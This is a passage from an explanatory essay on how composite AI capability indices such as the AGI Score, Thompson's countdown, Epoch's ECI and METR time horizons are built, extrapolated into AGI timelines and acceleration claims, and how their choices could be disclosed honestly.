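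Scores without a natural unit can still rank models. The AI judge that doubled or tripled the scores of new models on the RLI still ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. Rankings are less reliable when the gap is small, because a change in the weights can reverse them. In 2025, Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four, but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858). Almost no change in the weights would reverse the order of two models that completed 6 projects and 99.

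A score can also track a specific milestone. The first agent to pass 120 of the RLI's projects will have reached one, even though it won't have automated half of remote work. Single items in the AGI Score can also serve as milestones. One tests whether a model can recall the main conflict of a film it was shown the previous weekend. GPT-5 couldn't do this, and a later model that can will have gained a definite ability, whatever its total score.

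## Reading a score as a timetable

People who hear that something is 57% complete tend to ask when it will be finished. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an AGI Score of 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and the score would reach 100% in January 2029.

### Dates from two scores

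The table draws the same kind of straight line through other ways of scoring the two models.

| Way of scoring | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Date of 100% on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three memory domains merged | 28.8% | 64.6% | End of 2027 |
| Published AGI Score | 27% | 57% | January 2029 |
| Three kinds of memory storage as separate domains | 22.5% | 47.5% | September 2030 |
| Half of the weight on speed | 28.3% | 45% | Mid-2033 |
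| Fourati's coherence measure | 7% | 24% | Mid-2036 |
| Lowest domain score | 0% | 0% | Never |

Weak domains lower Fourati's measure more than they lower a plain average, and using it postpones the date by more than seven years. Correcting GPT-5's score to 23% delays it about ten more months, so the line reaches 100% in early 2037. If grading gave GPT-5 full marks for the notes it can save to a file, its AGI Score would rise to 67% and the date would move forward to August 2027.

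Two scores also fit many different curves. If the AGI Score grows by the same factor every 29 months, it reaches 100% in mid-2027, but if it follows an S-curve, it reaches 95% in 2030 and never quite gets to 100%.

The line looks least plausible when the score is split into its ten domains. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, which supplied 10 of the 30 points gained, so those domains can't add any more. The two models tied on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If each domain continued at its own pace until it reached full marks, the total would be about 74% in January 2029 and would never exceed 77%.

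Two zeros for memory storage show that neither model had the ability, but they don't indicate how soon a model might get it. The hearing score rose from zero for GPT-4 to 6 for GPT-5, although a line drawn through GPT-4 and an older text-only model would have predicted that AI would never hear.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't draw any of these lines. They comment on timing only once, writing in October 2025 that barriers such as hallucinations and continual learning make a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year". That year has passed, and the straight line implies about 74% for the best model of December 2026, but there is no newer score to compare it with.

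### Thompson's countdown

One well-known percentage is explicitly a countdown to AGI. Alan Thompson, an AI consultant and newsletter writer, has kept this running estimate of progress since 2020. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2026) defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human and can act in the physical world through a body. A much stricter definition on the same page requires a machine to understand the world as well as any human in practically every field.

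The scale has three rough milestones. Around 50%, models should be helpful, honest and harmless, and above all truthful. Around 60%, a language model should control a body that moves and handles objects on its own. Around 80%, a robot should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Between these milestones, Thompson reads the news and decides how far each event moves the score.

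| Date | Countdown | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% | Google's Transformer, the design behind most language models |
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
| May 2022 | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind model that plays games and controls a robot arm |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 61% | Google's Gemini Ultra passes 90% on MMLU |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3 |
| April 2025 | 94% | A humanoid robot, 1X's NEO, works in a home |
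| September 2025 | 95% | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a whole humanoid body |

The method has some merits. Thompson dates every change, gives a reason and links to the evidence, so readers can see what he counted. He also leaves the number unchanged for much of what he logs. In spring 2026 he recorded statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and by Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, that AGI had already arrived, but he left the countdown at 97%. At 98% he noted that the new robots managed to screw in a light bulb only 36% of the time, so the requirement to assemble IKEA furniture was still unmet.

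But the points have no fixed size. Gemini Ultra's exam result moved the countdown from 56% to beyond the mark reserved for physical embodiment. The exam involved no robot, though earlier entries had described language models steering robots. In January 2026, the countdown rose by a point with the news that Google and Boston Dynamics planned to combine their technology. It had passed the mark for truthfulness in June 2023, but in February 2025 Thompson recorded that GPT-4.5 made things up on 19% of the questions in one test. Another person using the same definition and the same news could easily have set the score twenty points lower.

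Readers have fitted curves to the countdown to predict when it will reach 100%. Thompson published four of their projections in 2023, which gave dates of January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 and October 2026. By the end of July 2026, three of those dates had passed and the countdown stood at 98%. Those projections failed because the countdown slowed, gaining 40 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o3 but only 10 in the next 19 months. This is weak evidence that AI progress itself slowed, because most of what remained on the list by then was physical work, and because Thompson had fewer points left to award for each new advance as the countdown approached 100%.

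Thompson strongly disputes the AGI Score because it compares AI with a highly proficient person rather than an average one, leaves out the body, and rests on a contested theory of intelligence. He also thinks some of its authors, including a long-time critic of AI, were biased. His objection about the target has some merit because the two scales measure different things, and this explains part of the difference in their numbers. The countdown stood at 48% when GPT-4 came out and 94% when GPT-5 did. A straight line through those two values reaches 100% in December 2025, three years before the line through the AGI Scores does, but the countdown had reached only 96% by that December.

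### Straight lines and exponentials

A scale without a maximum has no 100% to project toward, but people still extend its trend. Of the two trends they cite most often, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in roughly straight lines and METR's time horizons rise exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time.

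According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimates were 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second gain was almost four times the first in hours, but the gains were 2.2 and 2.0 doublings, which is close to a steady pace.

Gregory Lewis, the critic of the ECI's equal steps, argues that the two charts are nearly the same picture on different axes. METR fits this formula to its results:

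chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. METR's formula is the ECI formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores. Since capability in METR's formula is the logarithm of the published time horizon, the time horizon grows exponentially if capability rises in a straight line.

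The conversion works in the other direction too. Suppose Epoch AI published a score that doubled with every five ECI points, with GPT-4 set to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 2, o3 about 20 and GPT-5 32. The same benchmark results would then produce a chart that curves steeply upward.

Lewis rejects hours as a measure of capability too. If they were the right unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the exponential trend may come partly from people, because the time a person needs grows very quickly as a task gets harder for them. Steady improvement in AI would then produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

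The choice of axis affects a timetable because it determines which trend gets extended. If the horizon keeps doubling at its average pace from o1 to Opus 4.6, once every 3.4 months, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in early 2027. If it instead keeps gaining the same number of hours each month, it will get there in 2042. GPT-5 came between those two models, so its horizon can be used to test both assumptions. Steady doubling predicts about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, and steady addition predicts about 7. The estimate was 3 hours, so steady doubling fits this period much better.

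Even so, not every doubling is equal. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured across the easier range would have looked fast for reasons that had little to do with the models.

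Errors in the level of the horizon have a smaller effect on a projected date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that shifts a date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but the data needed to test for this aren't public.

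### Where the bend goes

Claims that AI is accelerating usually come from fitting two straight lines to an index and comparing their slopes. The result depends heavily on where the analyst puts the break between them.

Suppose a company releases models in months 0, 4, 8 and 12 that score 100, 105, 110 and 115, a steady pace of 15 points a year. In month 14 it releases a model that scores 125. The table measures each later pace from the model at the break to the newest model.

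| Break | Later gain | Later pace | Ratio to earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 20 points in 10 months | 24 a year | 1.6 |
| Month 8 | 15 points in 6 months | 30 a year | 2 |
| Month 12 | 10 points in 2 months | 60 a year | 4 |

One surprising model produces all three ratios. If the next model comes in month 18 and scores 130, the company has returned to its old pace and the last ratio falls from 4 to 2, whereas it would have stayed high if the acceleration had lasted.

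Anthropic reported a real case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The company used its own version of the ECI, built on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It tried placing a break in the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Depending on the choice, the slope rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, gives the slopes as 15.5 points a year before that break and 28.8 after. A twenty-point gain would take about 15 months on the earlier slope and 8 on the later one. If the slope had instead risen from 15.5 by a factor of 4.3, the same gain would take less than 4 months.

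Anthropic acknowledges in the card that this rests on limited evidence. The trend uses only models that set a new high, so it has few points, and few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. The company said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. It also concluded that AI assistance hadn't doubled its pace. From interviews with staff, it attributed the gains to human research, although it said this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

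More models were available by November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including results for unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the remaining figures. Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

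The extra models do weaken the idea of a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that the internal models rule this out. A jump combined with a faster pace remains possible. When dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well.

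The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and the pace for Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. A one-time gain from reasoning training would leave the pace at its new level, while AI that speeds up its own development could push it higher.

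### Gaps in months

Publishers also convert the gap between two models' scores into time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

One way to get such a figure is to find when the leaders had the follower's current score. Kimi scored 46 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5, from July, scores 44 on that version, and GPT-6 Astra, which was on the index by September, scores 57. The leaders therefore probably passed Kimi's level between July and September, two to five months before Raschka's calculation. Kimi's gap of about 19 points from the top can correspond to a lag of only three months because the leaders had gained about 21 points since July.

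Another way to convert a gap in points into time is to divide it by the pace of progress. In the redrawn charts, dprkay converts a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between versions of the same model into three weeks, at 29 points a year. At the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, the same gap would be between five and six weeks. If the leaders speed up, a follower that stays the same number of points behind will appear to be catching up when the gap is measured in months.

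Neither calculation shows when the follower will catch up. A three-month lag means the leaders had the follower's current score three months ago. The follower will reach the leaders' current score in three months only if it improves as fast as they recently did, and by then they will have improved further. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the gap to the companies' internal models is probably larger.

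### What a forecast would need

A forecast should at least be tested on scores that weren't used to make it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, compared their predictions with later results, then added another result to the fit and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit for these was usually a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, had not sped up, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

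Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate because several curves did nearly as well as the best one. Of the eight curves, one goes to infinity on a particular date and another rises at a constant rate forever. The main test also extended only six months ahead, which is weak support for a date several years away.

The agreement between measures may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because changes in the tests could explain the acceleration in both. Lewis points out that METR's tasks come mainly from two collections, one of very short software actions and one of longer projects. Progress sped up in 2024, at about the point where models moved from the first collection to the second. New reasoning benchmarks were also entering the ECI at that time.

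A forecast also needs to explain what produces the trend. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace at Anthropic. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the total requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises her estimate to about ten times. The boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

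Anthropic had reached a very different answer in a similar calculation for Mythos Preview. Its staff reported working about four times as fast, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold speedup, roughly ten times what they reported. Cotra estimates that 10-fold would be enough and cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12-fold. That speedup could explain the doubling on her assumptions, but it is far too small on Anthropic's earlier ones. The index's slope is the same in both cases, so it can't show which assumptions are right. Cotra also projects superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation.

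Evidence from outside the benchmarks helps, but it can also mislead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. The rising total doesn't show whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

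The dates matter more now, but METR's November review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

For the AGI Score, the most useful evidence would probably be about memory, since a model can't reach 100% without it, however fast the other domains improve. Thompson, who logs this kind of research, raised his countdown by a point in November 2025 for a Google design that lets a model keep learning while people use it. He left it unchanged in April 2026 after a method that adjusts part of a model during use, which he considered only a stepping stone. A forecaster would want to know whether either approach would let a model used by millions of people remember a film's plot for a week, and what that would cost.

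## How authors can state their choices

Statisticians who rank countries have argued for decades about how to publish composite indices honestly, and most of their advice applies to AI indices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collects much of that advice.

### The OECD's ten steps

The OECD divides building a composite index into ten steps. Builders first define what they want to measure and select the data. They then fill in missing values, check how the components correlate, put them on one scale, and weight and combine them. Finally, they test how much the result depends on these choices, break the total into its parts, compare it with related measures, and decide how to present it. The OECD also advises them to document each step as they finish it, so that the explanation is ready when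 they publish the results.

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and the handbook has no formula for the right ones. The OECD also warns that equal weights, the most common choice, can hide a lack of evidence. It doesn't reject an index for these reasons, as long as the builders are open about the whole process.

The seventh step consists of uncertainty analysis, which measures how far the results move when the builders vary their choices, and sensitivity analysis, which identifies which choices are responsible. The OECD demonstrates both on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index that combines eight indicators, such as patents, internet use and years of schooling. A computer ranked 23 countries repeatedly, each time with a random combination of methods. It could drop one indicator, change the normalization, pick one of three ways to set the weights, and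 use the opinions of any of 20 experts. It then combined the indicators with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or a method that compares countries two at a time.

On average, a country moved almost three places from its original rank. With equal weights in both cases, South Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean and sixteenth under the geometric mean. The method of combining the indicators explained about a quarter of the variation in how far countries moved, dropping an indicator explained 15%, and normalization explained almost none. About half of the variation came from combinations of choices, which testing one choice at a time would have missed.

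The OECD concluded that if experts disagreed this much about how to build the index, it wasn't a robust measure of technological achievement. When the OECD assumed everyone agreed on the arithmetic mean, the ranking became much more stable.

### Ravallion's critique

Ravallion, who criticized the Human Development Index for its trade-offs, calls a composite index a "mashup" if neither theory nor established practice limits what its producer includes or how they weight it (*Mashup Indices of Development*, 2011). GDP isn't a mashup, because economic theory justifies using market prices as the weights. His most ambitious example is *Newsweek*'s ranking of the "World's Best Countries", which combined many indicators, some of them mashups themselves. Finland fell from first to 17th when Ravallion put all the weight on health, and China rose from 66th to 13th when he put it all on economic dynamism.

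By this definition, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a mashup, because Artificial Analysis is free to choose both the benchmarks and the weights. The AGI Score is partly a mashup, because psychological theory guided the choice of domains but not their weights.

Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to determine how much each benchmark counts, but that probably wouldn't satisfy Ravallion either. The Worldwide Governance Indicators also use statistically estimated weights, and Ravallion still calls the result a mashup because it isn't clear what the estimates measure. He adds that such methods make sense only if every component is a sign of the same underlying thing. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that would be general capability, but Epoch AI's own research leaves open whether models have a single underlying ability.

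Ravallion wants producers to reveal an index's trade-offs in terms that readers can judge. The AGI Score has some odd trade-offs, such as giving a model one mark for moving a mouse pointer quickly, for example to draw circles, and one for remembering a user's preferences, so success at the first makes up for failure at the second. Readers can judge that trade-off more easily than a list of ten equal weights.

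Ravallion also distrusts a common test of robustness, in which producers change the weights and report that the new ranking correlates closely with the old one. The World Bank tried another method on its index of business regulation and got a correlation of 0.98, yet one country fell from about 50th place to 80th. Another of the bank's indices, which it uses to allocate aid, had a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version. Ravallion estimated that switching from equal weights to the bank's weights would change the aid of 31 out of 77 countries by at least 20%. A correlation describes the whole list, so a customer can learn little from it about the one model they are thinking of buying.

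Ravallion would keep these indices. He suggests websites where readers can set their own weights, as they can on the OECD's Better Life Index site, and he is sympathetic to replacing exact ranks with broad groups.

### A sensitivity test of the AGI Score

The AGI Score is easy to test in this way because Hendrycks and colleagues publish every domain score. The test below varies three choices:

- The list has all ten domains, or leaves out any one of them.
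- The weights are equal, or one of the remaining domains counts double.
- The mean is the arithmetic mean, or a stricter one that averages the square roots of the domain scores and squares the result. This is the power mean with *p* = ½. Unlike the geometric mean, it doesn't turn one zero into a total of zero.

The full list allows 11 sets of weights, and each of the ten shorter lists allows 10, which makes 111 versions. Calculating each version with two kinds of mean gives 222.

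| What changes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (published score) | 27% | 57% |
| Leave out any one domain | 21.1% to 30% | 52.2% to 63.3% |
| Double the weight of any one domain | 24.5% to 31.8% | 51.8% to 60.9% |
| Use the stricter mean | 15.4% | 49.1% |
| All 222 combinations | 9.2% to 35% | 36.1% to 67% |
| The middle 90% of the combinations | 11% to 31% | 43% to 63% |

GPT-5's lowest score comes from leaving out mathematics, doubling the weight of memory storage and using the stricter mean. Its highest comes from leaving out memory storage, doubling the weight of mathematics and using the arithmetic mean. Changing only one of the three choices at a time gives a range of 49% to 63%, less than half as wide as the range from changing them together.

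GPT-5 scores 23 to 46 points higher than GPT-4 in all 222 versions, so the claim that it is the better model on these domains holds whichever version is used. It scores more than halfway to AGI in 153 of them. An honest way to print the score would be "57% (36–67% under other choices)".

The range from 36% to 67% shows how GPT-5's score varies across the alternatives the tester allows. It is not a confidence interval, because there is no true score independent of these choices. Giving half the weight to memory or speed, or using the geometric mean, would widen the range, and so would a second grader who disagreed about some of the marks. A publisher who reports a range therefore has to list the alternatives behind it.

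### What three publishers disclose

| | AGI Score | Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Every ability and its marks | Nine benchmarks, with the number of tasks in each | A pool of benchmarks |
| What it leaves out | Physical skills, economic value | Speech and languages other than English | Benchmarks that produce Elo ratings |
| Who sets the weights | The authors | The company | A statistical fit |
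| Uncertainty | One mark per ability, with no range | Random error of less than 1 point | A 90% interval for most models |
| Changes | Two totals for GPT-5, 57% and 58% | Numbered versions with a history | Any score can shift when new results arrive |
| Stated limits | Other weights would be reasonable, and the total could mislead | May not apply to every use | Developers can optimize for benchmarks |

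Hendrycks and colleagues are the most open about what their number includes. Anyone can recompute it, and they say that the results depend on their choice of tasks and weights. They don't show how much the results would change under other choices, although a spreadsheet is enough to calculate this.

Artificial Analysis is most open about its procedures. For AA-Briefcase, the benchmark of consulting projects, it publishes the instructions it gives to models and judges, the software that runs the models, and a sample dataset. It uses AI judges from three companies to reduce bias towards any one family of models. If a company's servers keep failing during a test, Artificial Analysis withholds the affected results. It doesn't explain in its table of weights why one benchmark gets 15% and another 5%, though it has given some of the reasons in announcements, such as a preference for private tests.

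The OECD's advice doesn't resolve the conflict between keeping test questions secret and letting outsiders check them for errors. Publishing a sample of the questions is a reasonable compromise.

Epoch AI is the most informative about uncertainty, and it explains several weaknesses plainly. Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. A specialized model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its field. Epoch AI also follows the OECD's ninth step, which is to compare an index with related measures. It notes that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. This comparison helps readers interpret the points, even if the relationship has changed since.

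Epoch AI's interval and Artificial Analysis' margin of error address a narrower question than the OECD's. They estimate how much a score might move because of limited or noisy results. Readers could easily mistake them for the total uncertainty, which also includes the effect of choosing other benchmarks or another formula. Ho and colleagues tested some of these choices in the paper behind the ECI, and linking each score to such tests would help.

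### Publishing a profile

A profile shows the component scores side by side without combining them. The OECD illustrates why this is useful by comparing Finland and Japan, which score 74 and 70 out of 100 on the Technology Achievement Index. Finland gets 19 for patents and Japan gets 100, but for university enrolment in science and engineering Finland gets 100 and Japan gets 36. A government that saw only the totals would think the two countries had nearly the same strengths.

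Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a model's profile as well as its AGI Score. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia. GPT-5's profile, in the order of the paper's table, is 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. Its overall score of 57% doesn't show the zero, which is for long-term memory storage.

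A profile can also mislead, because a test may not measure the ability it is named for. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their tests combine abilities. Understanding a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory, so a low score on film questions doesn't show which of the three is missing.

ADELE is an attempt to solve this problem by rating tasks on 18 dimensions. Suppose one question needs specialist knowledge but hardly any reasoning, and another needs difficult reasoning but no specialist knowledge. On a benchmark of just these two questions, a model that gets one right scores 50%, whichever one it is. If the questions have separate ratings for knowledge and reasoning, the same two answers show where the model is weak.

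Each scale runs from 0, for a negligible demand, to "5+", for demands beyond the highest level that the rating instructions describe. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks. Each question gets 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. AI models do the rating because people could hardly produce that many.

Researchers use the ratings in two ways. They can run a model on the questions and see how its success rate changes as each demand increases, which gives them a profile of the model and lets them predict how it will do on questions it hasn't tried. They can also examine the benchmark. If the questions in a supposed reasoning test demand a lot of specialist knowledge, its score partly measures knowledge. If they all demand the same level of reasoning, the test can't distinguish among models above that level, or among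 models below it.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) conclude that their method can both explain and predict how models perform. They consider conventional benchmark scores bad at both. One of the co-authors writes in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the predictions extend to tasks unlike the ones used to make them, though he says he is probably somewhat biased.

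The main risk is that the raters are AI models too. If they misjudge what makes a question hard for another model, the profile will contain the same mistake. The first version also covers only text, so it couldn't have revealed GPT-5's weaknesses in vision and hearing.

The 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* recommends extending its scales as AI improves while keeping them compatible with the existing levels, so that adding a level 7 would not change the meaning of level 3. Publishers of composite indices could likewise add harder levels without redefining the old ones. They could also follow the paper in rating what each benchmark demands before they name a category after it.

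### The case for a single number

The OECD quotes a description of two schools of thought on whether to combine indicators into a single figure. Aggregators believe that such a figure can capture something real and attracts attention from the media and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators because they regard any weights as arbitrary.

Aggregators have a good argument for publishing a combined score, since anyone choosing one model must weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. If the publisher doesn't combine the scores, readers will do it themselves, with weights that nobody can inspect. A journalist given GPT-5's ten domain scores would probably average them and get 57%.

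Even Ravallion credits the Human Development Index with drawing attention to parts of human welfare that income doesn't capture well, and he notes that averaging several indicators can reduce the effect of errors in each. An AI index can offer the same benefits in a field where companies like to advertise their best result. Publishing both the total and the profile keeps these benefits and adds only a line of text or a small chart.

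### A model statement

A short note next to the score can cover the most important choices. For GPT-5's AGI Score, it could read:

> GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 marks on the AGI Score published in October 2025. A score of 100 would mean that a model can do everything on a list of abilities that the authors based on a theory of human intelligence. The list leaves out physical and specialized job skills. The authors chose to give each of ten areas 10 marks. Leaving out one area, doubling the weight of another or using a stricter average gives scores from 36 to 67. GPT-5 got no marks for storing long-term memories. The score is not the share of human abilities or jobs that GPT-5 can handle, and it doesn't show when an AI will reach 100.

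The same facts can improve a headline:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is 57% of the way to human-level AI | GPT-5 earns 57 of 100 marks on a test of human abilities, but none for storing memories |

The first headline presents the score as a distance, which encourages readers to estimate an arrival date. The second names the unit and the most serious gap. Some editors will prefer the first because it is shorter and more exciting, but a publisher can make the second more likely by putting it at the top of the press release. The range is too much detail for a headline and belongs in the article's first paragraph.

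The note needs different wording for other indices. For the ECI, 100% has no meaning, so authors should name the two anchor models and explain that only the gaps between scores are meaningful. For the Intelligence Index, they should give the version number and warn readers not to compare the score with scores from earlier versions.

### Whether a note changes what readers understand

Ravallion calls for clearer warnings to users but doesn't test whether warnings work. The OECD, in a later publication with its own composite indices, writes that users often misinterpret such indices because their makers aren't transparent about how they produce them. If that is the cause, a clear note should help, though readers may skip it or remember only the number.

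The survey about a 30% chance of rain gives publishers a good reason to say what a percentage is a percentage of. But it only documents confusion, so publishers would still need to find out whether one extra sentence clears it up.

The publisher of an AI index could run an experiment to test whether the note or the profile helps people understand the headline score. It would randomly assign people to see the headline alone, the headline with the note, or the headline with the profile. Everyone would then answer the same questions, such as whether GPT-5 can do 57% of jobs, whether it can remember last week's conversation, and when they expect the score to reach 100. Asking again a week later would show whether people remembered the explanation as well as the number. If people who read the note were just as likely as those who saw only the headline to say that GPT-5 can do 57% of jobs, the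 publisher would need to rewrite the note or change the headline figure.
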